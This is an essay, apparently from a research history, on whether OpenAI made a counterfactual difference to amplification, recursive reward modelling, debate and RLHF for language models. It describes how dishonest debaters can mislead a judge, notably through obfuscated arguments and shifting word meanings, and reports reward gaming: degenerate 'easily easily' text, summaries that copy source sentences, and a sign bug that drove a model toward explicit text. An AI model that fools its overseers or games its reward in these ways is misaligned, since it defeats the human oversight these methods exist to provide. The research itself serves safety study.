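In Hex or Go, the goal comes from the rules, which determine who won, and the search uses that result to tell good moves from bad. In amplification, the goal comes only from how a person divides a question and weighs the replies. Someone judging a plan for a new bus network, for example, decides how much extra cost to accept for a shorter wait. Christiano and colleagues claimed only to have shown that a similar loop still works when nothing else defines the task.

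Expert iteration is closer to an independent rediscovery than anything in the history of preference learning. Christiano had described his training loop in 2014, and there is no sign that the game researchers got theirs from him or that he needed their work. But they rediscovered only the training loop. Researchers whose program can count its wins have no reason to put a person in that loop, so without Christiano, expert iteration might have remained a way to win games for some years.

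Other safety researchers knew about the problem that amplification tries to solve, which is where to find an overseer intelligent enough to assess an AI system's actions. In MIRI's agenda for machine learning, Taylor et al. (2016) ask how to train a system so that "intelligent overseers" can assess its actions more meaningfully, but they leave open where those overseers would come from.

### Recursive reward modelling at DeepMind

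In November 2018, a month after the amplification paper, Leike and his colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The proposal extends the 2017 preference method by having already trained agents help a person judge tasks that are too hard to judge alone. For example, reading a thousand novels to train a system that writes them would take a person too long. One assistant could summarise the plot, another could check whether the characters stay consistent, and the person could rate the novel with their help. The researchers would train each assistant by the same method on its own, easier task.

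Recursive reward modelling differs from the 2018 amplification experiments mainly in what the model learns from. In those experiments, the model copied the combined answer. In recursive reward modelling, the assisted person only judges the agent's behaviour, and the agent looks for whatever behaviour earns a good judgement. This is useful when people can recognise a good result but couldn't produce one.

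It is hard to call recursive reward modelling a separate invention. Christiano and colleagues had suggested the same variation in their paper, in which a person helped by copies of the model could define a reward for the model to maximise. In January 2016 Christiano had also defined a version of HCH in which the system maximises the evaluation of a person who can consult it. His Arthur of 2014 already worked by seeking Hugh's rating. Recursive reward modelling is therefore closer to Christiano's first version than his own 2018 experiments are. Leike had written the preference paper with him in 2017, and *Scalable agent alignment* cites Christiano among the writers whose definitions of the problem it builds on.

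DeepMind turned the idea into a programme for a team. The show notes to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* describe Leike as head of DeepMind's agent alignment team, one of three teams in its technical AGI group, with recursive reward modelling as his focus. By the end of the decade, a second large company was paying people to work on this. If OpenAI hadn't existed, Christiano could plausibly have developed amplification at DeepMind, with Leike as a colleague.

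Leike might have thought of the idea without Christiano. Anyone who trains systems on human judgements will eventually reach a task that people can't judge, and trying help from another system is natural. But natural ideas can still take years, and there is no dated evidence that anyone at DeepMind had this one before Christiano published it.

### Testing with people

In a 2016 post, Christiano recommended testing amplification on people first, without AI. A person who thinks for an hour takes the place of the model, and the experiment tests whether many such people, each working on a small piece of a problem, can do better than any of them alone.

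Ought, a San Francisco non-profit founded by the researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller, took up this work under the name factored cognition. In one experiment, programmers each worked on a problem for ten minutes, with only the code and notes that earlier programmers had left. Ought's experiments didn't settle whether people can divide up difficult, open-ended questions in this way, but they did show that a small organisation with no large models of its own could study half of the method. Ought later turned to building research tools with language models.

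Ought was independent of OpenAI but not of Christiano, who sat on its board. *Amplification Discussion Notes* summarises an online conversation between Christiano, Stuhlmüller, the researcher Wei Dai and a fourth participant about how to amplify people. Christiano suggested, for instance, that someone who is asked for a typical example of human work could start from a real one and reason by analogy. Ought is good evidence that the human experiments would have gone ahead without OpenAI, but it provides no evidence that they would have done so without Christiano.

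### Testing with books

The first large test with both people and language came from OpenAI in September 2021. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Jeff Wu and colleagues trained versions of its large language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short sections of a book, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each stage. To judge a later stage, they read the summaries from the previous stage instead of the novel, so they could supervise the work without having read the book.

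The model produced sensible summaries of entire books, but they matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5 per cent of books. They often read like lists of events. This is a predictable weakness of the method, because a summary of chapter two may leave out a detail that seems trivial until chapter thirty.

Wu and colleagues replaced two of the 2018 simplifications by using judgements from real people and ordinary prose as the material. But a fixed procedure still split the books into parts. Books are also unusually easy to split, because a summary of summaries is still a summary, while an economic policy or a scientific theory is harder to divide into parts that combine this way. The book study left open the main doubt about amplification in 2016, which was whether a person can find the right subquestions for a problem like that.

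The study also combined the two lines of work. It used human comparisons to train a reward model, as in Leike's proposal, and both Christiano and Leike were authors. Christiano had left OpenAI by the time it came out, and Leike had joined that year. The study had five other authors, including Wu, and built on several years of OpenAI's work on summaries, so neither Christiano nor Leike alone accounts for it.

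### Separate answers for the idea and the tests

OpenAI made almost no counterfactual difference to the idea of amplification. Christiano had published it before the company existed, other donors paid for its development, and its critics worked elsewhere. Christiano himself made a large difference. Without him, someone would probably have combined the game researchers' loop with human judgement eventually, but nobody else was visibly close in 2016, so a delay of three to five years seems more likely than one or two. The estimated delay for preference learning is much shorter because several groups had most of the pieces.

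OpenAI perhaps saved a year on the 2018 experiments. Christiano needed a collaborator who could train networks, and he could have found one at Berkeley or DeepMind. He might also not have bothered, since two years earlier he had thought machine-learning researchers had little to gain from the problem. That would have been a modest loss, because the experiments settled so little.

The book study depended on OpenAI much more. A method that relies on a model's answers to subquestions is of little use until those answers are good, and in practice good answers required a far larger language model than Christiano had in 2018. When Wu and colleagues began, hardly anyone outside OpenAI had a model like GPT-3 they could retrain, and Ought and Berkeley had not built one.

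## Did debate depend on Irving and Christiano working together?

Debate is the only one of the four works that seems to have started at OpenAI. Christiano had published the ideas behind preference learning and amplification before he joined, and a group centred on Google Brain wrote *Concrete Problems*. Debate has no such history from before 2017, when Irving left Google Brain and began working with Christiano. If bringing people together at OpenAI ever produced an idea that none of them would have had alone, debate is the most likely example.

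Beth Barnes, who later ran the human experiments, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that Christiano came up with amplification and Irving with debate. Irving credited Christiano with a larger role in debate than Barnes did. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he said he got to debate by thinking about amplification and "talking a bunch with Paul Christiano". He worried that splitting every question into parts would be too inefficient to compete with less safe ways of training. He was also considering a scheme in which one model answers a question, another explains the answer, and a third explains the explanation. This seemed to him to add complexity endlessly until he thought about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. If each explainer looked for flaws in the previous one's work, the scheme would become a game with a winner and a loser, and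 machine learning had just become extremely good at such games.

The date of the idea matters for credit. Debate probably took shape in late 2017, within about half a year of Irving's arrival at OpenAI. Irving said "AlphaGo", but he was impressed that the program trained on the results of its own search, which fits AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, better than the original program. By January 2018 he was discussing debate at a retreat run by the Future of Humanity Institute.

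### How the game works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a training method in which two copies of a model answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which copy said the most useful true things. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Both copies may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a bad one. After training, a developer can ask the model for an answer without running a debate.

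Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's last statement, so the judge sees a single line of argument out of the huge number they could have had, without a list of every fact about beaches, prices and February weather.

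The bet that honesty is the winning strategy depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question, and the answer could differ between subjects.

Adding the game to amplification can greatly reduce the number of steps. Suppose there are 1,024 destinations and the person can only compare two at a time. Amplification would need ten levels of subquestions, like the rounds of a knockout tournament. Debate needs two statements, because if Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can win by naming a better one. The person also doesn't have to think of the right subquestions. Irving's example was a panel that assesses job applicants and never thinks to ask whether an applicant's name is influencing it. The bias could go unnoticed through every round of questions in amplification, but in debate one of the models can gain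 by pointing it out.

### Counting primes with an argument

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the person with a quick, reliable program, H, which reads the debate about a question q and says yes or no. Alice wants a yes and Bob wants a no. Alice can win if

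$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = \text{yes}$$

This means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a reply (x₂), and so on until H says yes. With one statement and no opponent, the method covers the problems in NP, whose answers are quick to check once supplied. With a number of turns that grows moderately with the length of the question, it covers PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists strongly suspect that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

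Their prime-counting example shows how a weak judge can settle a question too large for it. In a small version, the debaters must say how many prime numbers there are up to 16. Alice says seven, but the correct answer is six.

1. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She says four primes from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows there are only two in the upper half and disputes it.
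2. She splits the three into two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the two.
3. She splits the two into one from 9 to 10 and one from 11 to 12. Bob disputes 9 to 10.
4. She now has to say which of those numbers is prime, and picks 9. The judge sees that 9 is 3 times 3, and Alice loses.

The judge only had to add small numbers and check whether one number was prime. Each step halves the range, so a lie about how many primes there are up to a billion would take about 30 steps to expose. If Alice had given the correct count, six, Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

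The proof takes two sentences, because a textbook theorem already equates PSPACE with games of this kind. Another standard definition of PSPACE uses problems that a computer solves by repeatedly breaking them into smaller ones. Irving and colleagues matched the game definition to debate and the other to amplification. Somebody who knew both definitions and had read Christiano's posts could therefore have gone from amplification to debate without meeting him.

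Complexity theorists had even studied the set-up 18 years before OpenAI existed. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites work from 1997 by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian, who analysed two all-powerful provers competing to convince a limited judge. Their work is a precedent for the mathematics, but they were studying how few rounds such a contest needs, not how to train a model to be honest.

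The theorem also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system can provide. Bob, for example, could tell where Alice was lying because he knew how many primes were in each half.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

The only machine-learning experiment in the 2018 paper used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to identify a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters, who could see the whole image, took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They couldn't misreport a pixel but could choose to reveal misleading ones.

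| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar names a digit in advance | Honest side wins, liar need not name one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The gains in the third column are large, but they compare an easier choice with a harder one. When the liar has named a digit, the judge chooses between two digits, whereas with random pixels it chooses among ten. The last column is a closer comparison, because the liar wins if the judge picks any of the nine wrong digits. By that measure, debate added about 12 points with four pixels and 15 with six. Irving and colleagues preferred the version with a named digit because it is closer to a real debate, in which both sides start by stating an answer.

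They also didn't train the debaters. A search program chose each pixel by trying 10,000 continuations and checking how the judge would react. So the experiment shows that honesty has an advantage in this game when both sides play well, but not that two models would learn to play it honestly.

None of this needed OpenAI's computers. The judge was the example network from a public tutorial with a different input. The search took more computation, about 1.6 million continuations per image with six pixels, nine possible lies and three repeats of each game. But each continuation needed only one pass through a tiny network, so a university group could have run the search.

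Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. Two players saw the photograph and argued in words, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. Irving and colleagues reported that lying was extremely difficult against someone who knew how to play. But these games were informal, with colleagues as players, and the contents of a pet photograph are much easier to debate than economic policy.

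According to the acknowledgements, Schulman made detailed comments on the paper and suggested changes to its structure, and Olah helped design the experiments. But Leike, who commented on early versions, was at DeepMind, so Irving could get good criticism from outside the company as well as from the people he saw every day.

### Human debates about physics

An obvious objection is that human debates often reward confidence instead of truth. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They replied that an equally capable opponent has every reason to expose deception. Only experiments with people could test this, because language models in 2018 couldn't hold a debate.

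Irving hired Barnes, who had been research assistant to Shane Legg at DeepMind, to run experiments in which people debated each other. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work she did with Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang in the second half of 2019. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need understanding more than calculation. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Two people who understood the answer debated before a judge who didn't, with one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

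The early debates were far from reliable, even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject by asking new ones. The team therefore made debaters choose one disputed claim at a time and argue only about that. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. Barnes told AXRP that, in a question about icebergs, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus its air bubble in another.

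The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which meaning would be convenient. The copy has to pick a meaning, and the debater can quote its reply to the judge. Because people can't be copied as AI models easily can, the team devised approximations, such as having teams of two play each side.

Barnes traced the idea to a conversation. She had been trying to make debaters commit to all their claims in advance, which would have taken far too much writing. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had once done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory and suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater. This is a small example of an informed colleague's contribution that an author list wouldn't show.

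### Arguments too long to check

Barnes and Christiano fixed one problem after another until they met one they couldn't fix, which they call the obfuscated-arguments problem. A liar presents a long argument that contains a fatal error, but neither debater knows where the error is. The honest debater can only say there must be a mistake somewhere, and the liar replies that an honest opponent could point to it.

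In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but whose factors nobody has published. A liar who wants to deny that it has prime factors picks a number X and claims that there are none below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. They thought this trick would be easy to discredit, because a judge can learn that factoring is hard, but they worried that liars could do the same thing with ordinary physics.

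In their recipe, the liar picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. He then supports it with more claims of the same kind. After enough repetitions, the argument contains several substantial falsehoods, and the liar doesn't need to know which they are. As far as they could tell, a liar could construct an argument like this for every physics question they were studying, and they published a few examples.

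Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. The judge can't simply reject every long argument either, because honest arguments about difficult subjects are often long too. A liar can always claim that an honest argument contains a hidden mistake, and to the judge that argument looks almost the same as one that does contain a mistake.

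This undid much of the hope from the PSPACE result. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, when debaters have limited ability, a judge can only trust arguments that are small enough for the debaters to check thoroughly, or robust enough to survive a few errors. An expert's intuition, built up over thousands of cases, may not reduce to such an argument. They thought the same problem could affect amplification.

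The evidence for this is only suggestive. Barnes said in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that liars can do this, and that judges might learn to recognise some of these arguments. She still thought debate was significantly less powerful than they had hoped. Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier. The new finding from the human experiments was that a person could create it on purpose, in plain-English arguments about icebergs and train tracks.

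This was probably the most useful result of OpenAI's work on debate, and it depended very little on technology. The team needed a physics book, some contractors, a simple web interface and several researchers with months to spend finding out how people cheat. Ought could have run such a project, since it was already testing amplification with people. OpenAI contributed by letting Irving hire somebody for it.

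### Later work with Irving

Irving continued to work on debate after he moved to DeepMind. In 2022, he said on AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* that he was still working towards the full system but had not yet built it. One of his DeepMind projects trained a model to support its claims with quotations, partly so that future debates could end in facts a person can check.

Irving's most important later result on debate is in a 2023 paper with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. In the original theory, an honest debater might need an impossibly large amount of computing to defend the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed rules under which the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the work of solving the problem itself, even if the liar has unlimited computing. For a task of a million steps, the honest debater needs roughly 20 million, leaving aside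 constant factors. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is. A person could help train a model to write contracts by judging the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. The rules also work when human judgements vary at random.

However, the model must be able to write out its reasoning in steps that a person could check, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this is a serious restriction. An AI system may reach a conclusion through a short calculation, but reaching it in terms that people understand may take a far longer one, possibly too long for the system to produce. The natural solution is to split the problem into parts and follow only one, but this brings back the obfuscated-arguments problem.

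In 2025 Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, worked with Brown-Cohen and Piliouras to propose a possible solution called prover-estimator debate. One model splits a claim into smaller ones. The other gives each smaller claim a probability, so it doesn't have to find the false one. The first model then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent uses. The main assumption is that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, and it is unclear how many important questions meet that condition.

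That year, Irving and colleagues at the institute also sketched a safety case for an AI research agent trained by debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Theirs requires that the agent has become good at the debate game, that being good at it makes the agent mostly honest, that the agent stays honest in use, and that occasional errors are tolerable. The obfuscated-arguments problem directly threatens the second requirement.

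Experiments with AI debaters still lag well behind the theory. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of argument, whereas people can keep going for hours.

### Later work without Irving or Christiano

The best-known human experiment after Barnes's took place at New York University in 2023, and neither Irving nor Christiano was among its authors. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researchers hired half of the university's debate team. The debaters argued about a story that the judge had not read, and could show the judge verified quotations from it. Other judges heard from a single "consultant", who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Julian Michael and colleagues, who ran the experiment, reported that judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultation,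 compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

That is good evidence that an opponent helps. It doesn't show that debate is reliable enough, because Barnes and colleagues had set a target of more than 90 per cent. They had first planned to compare debate with weaker methods, but dropped that plan partly because they wanted a format in which honesty had an obvious, systematic advantage. Questions about a story also differ from physics puzzles, because a well-chosen quotation can settle an argument about a plot and it is harder to hide a mistake in a long series of steps.

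Anthropic took up debate in 2023. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) presented debates between AI models with a human moderator as his group's main agenda for scalable oversight. He wrote in his slides that the agenda drew heavily on Irving, Christiano and Amodei's paper and on later work by Irving, Barnes and others. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* also builds on the original proposal, and thanks Irving and Leike among many others.

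Other people can continue the research without Irving and Christiano, but that doesn't show that debate would have existed without them. Nobody in this later work arrived at debate independently. Bowman's group started from Irving and Christiano's paper, and Amodei, the paper's third author, runs Anthropic.

### The meeting or the building

Debate arguably didn't depend on working with Christiano or at OpenAI, because its ingredients were public. Christiano had been describing amplification online since 2014, DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero, and the link between games and PSPACE was in textbooks. People could also have reached the general idea in many ways. Irving said in 2022 that debate in the broadest sense is just having models critique themselves, and that he was fairly confident this would happen in some form. Engineers who used one model to check another's work would probably have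 arrived at this broad version within a few years.

But others had the same ingredients and did something different with them. DeepMind was the best placed, because it had made AlphaGo Zero and employed Leike, who was working on learning from human judgements. In November 2018, Leike proposed giving the judge helpers, not opponents. This suggests that the step from helpers to opponents wasn't obvious even to somebody thinking about the same problem, though the evidence is weaker than it looks because Leike had already read a draft on debate and had no reason to invent it again.

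Irving's account more directly supports the view that debate depended on the two working together. He was discussing amplification with Christiano, its inventor, when AlphaGo Zero suggested a different approach. Irving brought a worry about efficiency and an interest in games, and Christiano brought the problem and several years of thought about it. They had had overlapping circles since at least 2016, when *Concrete Problems* thanked Irving for discussions, but that looser contact had not produced debate. AlphaGo Zero didn't exist yet, however, so it's impossible to say whether they lacked regular conversation or only AlphaGo Zero's example.

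If Irving and Christiano had never worked together, debate as a precise game with a theory behind it would plausibly have come two or three years later, though vaguer forms of AI critique might have appeared almost as early as they did. If OpenAI had never existed, the expected delay is shorter, perhaps a year, because the two might well have worked together elsewhere. Irving already worked at Google Brain, and several researchers there had just written a paper with Christiano. DeepMind researchers had co-written another with him. Although neither lab had hired both of them, either could have done so.

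OpenAI's contribution to the idea was therefore to employ Irving and Christiano in the same place at the right time. It contributed more to the human experiments, because it paid a team to spend months on debates between people when no product or benchmark required it. A rival could easily have afforded that, but would have needed somebody like Irving to ask for it.

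## What did OpenAI's computing, language models and engineers add?

Christiano planned to move quickly from games to language. He expected to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification with language models around the end of that year. He later said both plans were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. He already had the method and some very good colleagues, so the causes of the delay are evidence of what else the research needed.

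He made the first attempt in mid-2017 with Alec Radford. Radford had recently trained a network only to predict the text of product reviews, and found that it could then learn to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with very few labelled examples. For the prototype they used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The results didn't look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI built its later language models on the Transformer, which Google published at about the same time, so part of what the two men lacked in 2017 came from Google.

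Irving started a larger team in 2018 to fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. The team worked next to the group developing GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, which gave Irving early access to a good model. Because GPT-2 was still in development, the team had to build a lot of software for working with large models before it could finish its first project in September 2019.

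### Three papers on language

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported the team's first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model wrote four continuations of a book excerpt, a contractor picked the best, and a reward model learned to predict the contractor's choice, much as in the 2017 work on games.

Language brought a new difficulty, which is that a model can raise its score by abandoning normal English. When the researchers rewarded cheerful text with no safeguard, the model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

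$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the excerpt, y is the continuation and r is the reward model's score. The fraction compares how likely the model in training is to write that continuation (π) with how likely the original model was (ρ), and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model in training is 10 times as likely as the original to write a continuation, and β is 0.1, the continuation loses 0.23 points. Ziegler and colleagues took this penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it for music and dialogue.

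The training worked well for style. People preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to those of the original model at least 86 per cent of the time, whether the contractors had rewarded cheerful writing or vivid description.

The method worked less well for summaries, even with 60,000 comparisons. The models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which skipped introductory chatter and copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. On Reddit posts, the contractors preferred these summaries to ones written by people by 96 to 4, but they liked the first three sentences of the post, copied without a model, slightly better. The reward model had learned the contractors' preferences, which differed from what the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some contractors were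 checking for copying because it was a quick way to check accuracy.

The team's next paper, written under Christiano, fixed most of this. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. After an adjustment for length, people preferred the larger model's summaries to the posters' own about 65 per cent of the time. Without that adjustment, they preferred the smaller model's summaries to the posters' 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent.

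Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then applied the method to almost anything a customer might type. They described the resulting models, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
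3. The model practised on about 31,000 further prompts and learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty like the one above.

People preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has the same 175 billion parameters, 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 was first given some worked examples to imitate. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3's. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT models' answers contained made-up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

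### What an outside group could have done

The table compares these three papers with the earlier experiments. The two right-hand columns show whether a university group with a good grant could have paid for the work, and whether it could have downloaded a suitable model at the time.

| Work | Largest model trained | Labels from people | Computing | Main result | University budget? | Public models at the time |
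|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 2017 (Christiano and colleagues) | Small networks for games and robots | 5,500 per Atari game | About a day on one graphics chip per Atari run | Agents learned without seeing the score | Yes | None needed |
| Debate, 2018 | Small digit classifier | None | Not reported, but light | The honest side usually won | Yes | None needed |
| Amplification, 2018 | Roughly 30 million parameters | None | Not reported | A network learned five puzzles from its own combined answers | Probably | None needed |
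| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 774 million | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries | Not reported | Good style, copied summaries | Probably | GPT-2 at the same size |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 6.7 billion with human feedback | 64,832 | About 320 chip-days for the largest reinforcement-learning run | People preferred its summaries to the authors' own | Only with a large grant | GPT-2 at 1.5 billion; Google's T5 at up to 11 billion |
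| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 175 billion | Answers to 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000 | 65 petaflop/s-days, after 3,640 for GPT-3 | People preferred it to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time | At 1.3 billion, yes; at 175 billion, no | EleutherAI's models at 6 and 20 billion |

Until 2019, a lack of money or models would hardly have stopped anyone outside OpenAI from doing this kind of research. OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in August of that year, about a month before Ziegler and colleagues published their paper. Outsiders couldn't have started when Irving's team did, but they could have repeated the work soon afterwards. A group led by Florian Böhm was already running a smaller experiment of the same kind on news summaries.

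In 2020 an outside group could probably have reached the same main finding with GPT-2, though the summaries would have been worse because the model was older and had been trained on less text. The finding, that human feedback can improve summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size does, held for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the largest GPT-2 was slightly bigger than that.

The column on public models shows what outsiders could use, but it overstates what they would have had if OpenAI had never existed. GPT-2 was OpenAI's own model. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, set out to make an open version of GPT-3, so without OpenAI it would have had nothing to copy. Of the models listed, only Google's T5 clearly owed little to OpenAI.

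### Computing and unreleased models

The papers allow a rough estimate of what the computing alone cost. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues rented a machine with one graphics chip for about $700 a month. At that rate, the 320 chip-days for the largest run in 2020 would have cost about $7,400. Training a model of that size takes a more expensive chip, but even at five times the price the run would have cost about $37,000. The true cost was higher, because a research team makes many runs for each one it reports, but a university could still have paid it.

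Training the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing for the first step and 60 for reinforcement learning. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does a quadrillion calculations a second for a day. Training GPT-3, the model it started from, had taken 3,640, so the two steps added less than 2 per cent to the computing used.

If one graphics chip managed 30 trillion useful calculations a second, which is a guess, a hundred chips would have done the reinforcement learning in 20 days but needed more than three years to train GPT-3. OpenAI itself would have struggled to train GPT-3 in July 2017. Its 600 chips were probably slower than that, and even at that speed they would have needed more than six months with nothing else running.

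Ouyang and colleagues concluded that making a model follow people's intentions costs little compared with building the model. That applies to a company that already has a model, but a university group would have had to pay the other 98 per cent of the cost or persuade OpenAI to let it retrain GPT-3. OpenAI's main contribution to the later work was therefore a model that few others had, and its computing mattered chiefly because it had produced that model.

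Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of model size by training seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on different amounts of data. Doubling the number of human comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters would raise accuracy by about four points, and they found a gap of that size when they tested reward models of those two sizes on news articles.

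The gain from larger models is steady, with no threshold below which nothing works. For summaries, unreleased models made the results better and more convincing, but smaller models could have supported the same conclusion. A small model also did well in InstructGPT, where people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to GPT-3. But that version learned from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, and an outsider couldn't have downloaded a comparable model of that size before EleutherAI released one in 2021.

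Keeping GPT-3 private also gave OpenAI training data for InstructGPT, because outsiders could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's paid service and some of what they typed was used for training. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues trained two other versions of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different public collection of language tasks. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to one version's 78 per cent of the time and to the other's 79 per cent of the time. The public collections contained mostly tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification, but about 57 per cent of customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

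Some of that advantage comes from the test, which used prompts from the same service. The work did not depend entirely on customers either, since contractors wrote the first prompts at a time when people seldom gave GPT-3 instructions. A university could have paid contractors to do the same, but it would have had to guess what users wanted.

Some of the credit for the language models belongs to the safety researchers. Amodei is an author of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers and of the first two papers on language. Jeff Wu worked on all three papers on language and is also an author of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers. Daniel Ziegler is an author of the GPT-3 paper. If one of the five researchers helped to build the models, then without the five, GPT-3 might have come later or been weaker.

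### Engineers

The engineering on the first project was harder than you would expect from the method. Ziegler and colleagues at first had contractors judge the model while it was still learning, as in the work on Atari, so they had to collect judgements, train the reward model and train the language model in one connected system. A bug in any part could stop the whole system, and the researchers often noticed that the quality of the judgements had fallen only after a run was over.

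One bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The model still wrote fluent English, but training now rewarded the text that contractors would rate lowest. The contractors had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit passages, so the model soon wrote only those, even when the excerpt it was given was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

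The 2020 team abandoned the combined system and sent contractors large batches of comparisons between rounds of training. The advice to work this way was in the 2019 paper, which anyone could read, so later groups got some of the benefit of OpenAI's engineering for free. But they didn't get software they could use for large models, because OpenAI's public code from 2019 worked only with the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about a sixth of the size used in the main experiments.

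Stiennon and colleagues thank four people for training and evaluating the models that the project started from. They also thank six people by name for work on the computing infrastructure, and Scott Gray for writing fast low-level programs for the graphics chips. None of the eleven is an author of the paper. If OpenAI had paid each of them the $300,000 a year in salary and bonus that it offered its founding team, their pay would have totalled $3.3 million a year, about three times the annual grant to Russell's centre at Berkeley.

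Those engineers were building language models for the whole company, and the safety team used their work without paying for it. This is the clearest benefit of doing safety research inside a laboratory that builds large models. It would be hard to reproduce with a grant, because no funder of a summarisation project would pay for eleven engineers. Google and DeepMind could have offered the same arrangement, since they also employed engineers who trained large networks.

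Relying on colleagues' models also meant working to their schedule, and Irving's team had to spend part of 2018 and 2019 building tools around a model that was still changing. A team that had waited for the public release of GPT-2 would have started later, but with a finished model.

### Paid labellers

Labellers are the easiest of the four inputs to buy. The 2019 project hired them through the data company Scale AI. Later projects also recruited people through the freelancing site Upwork, and the 2020 project used a third supplier, Lionbridge. All three companies would have sold the same labour to a university.

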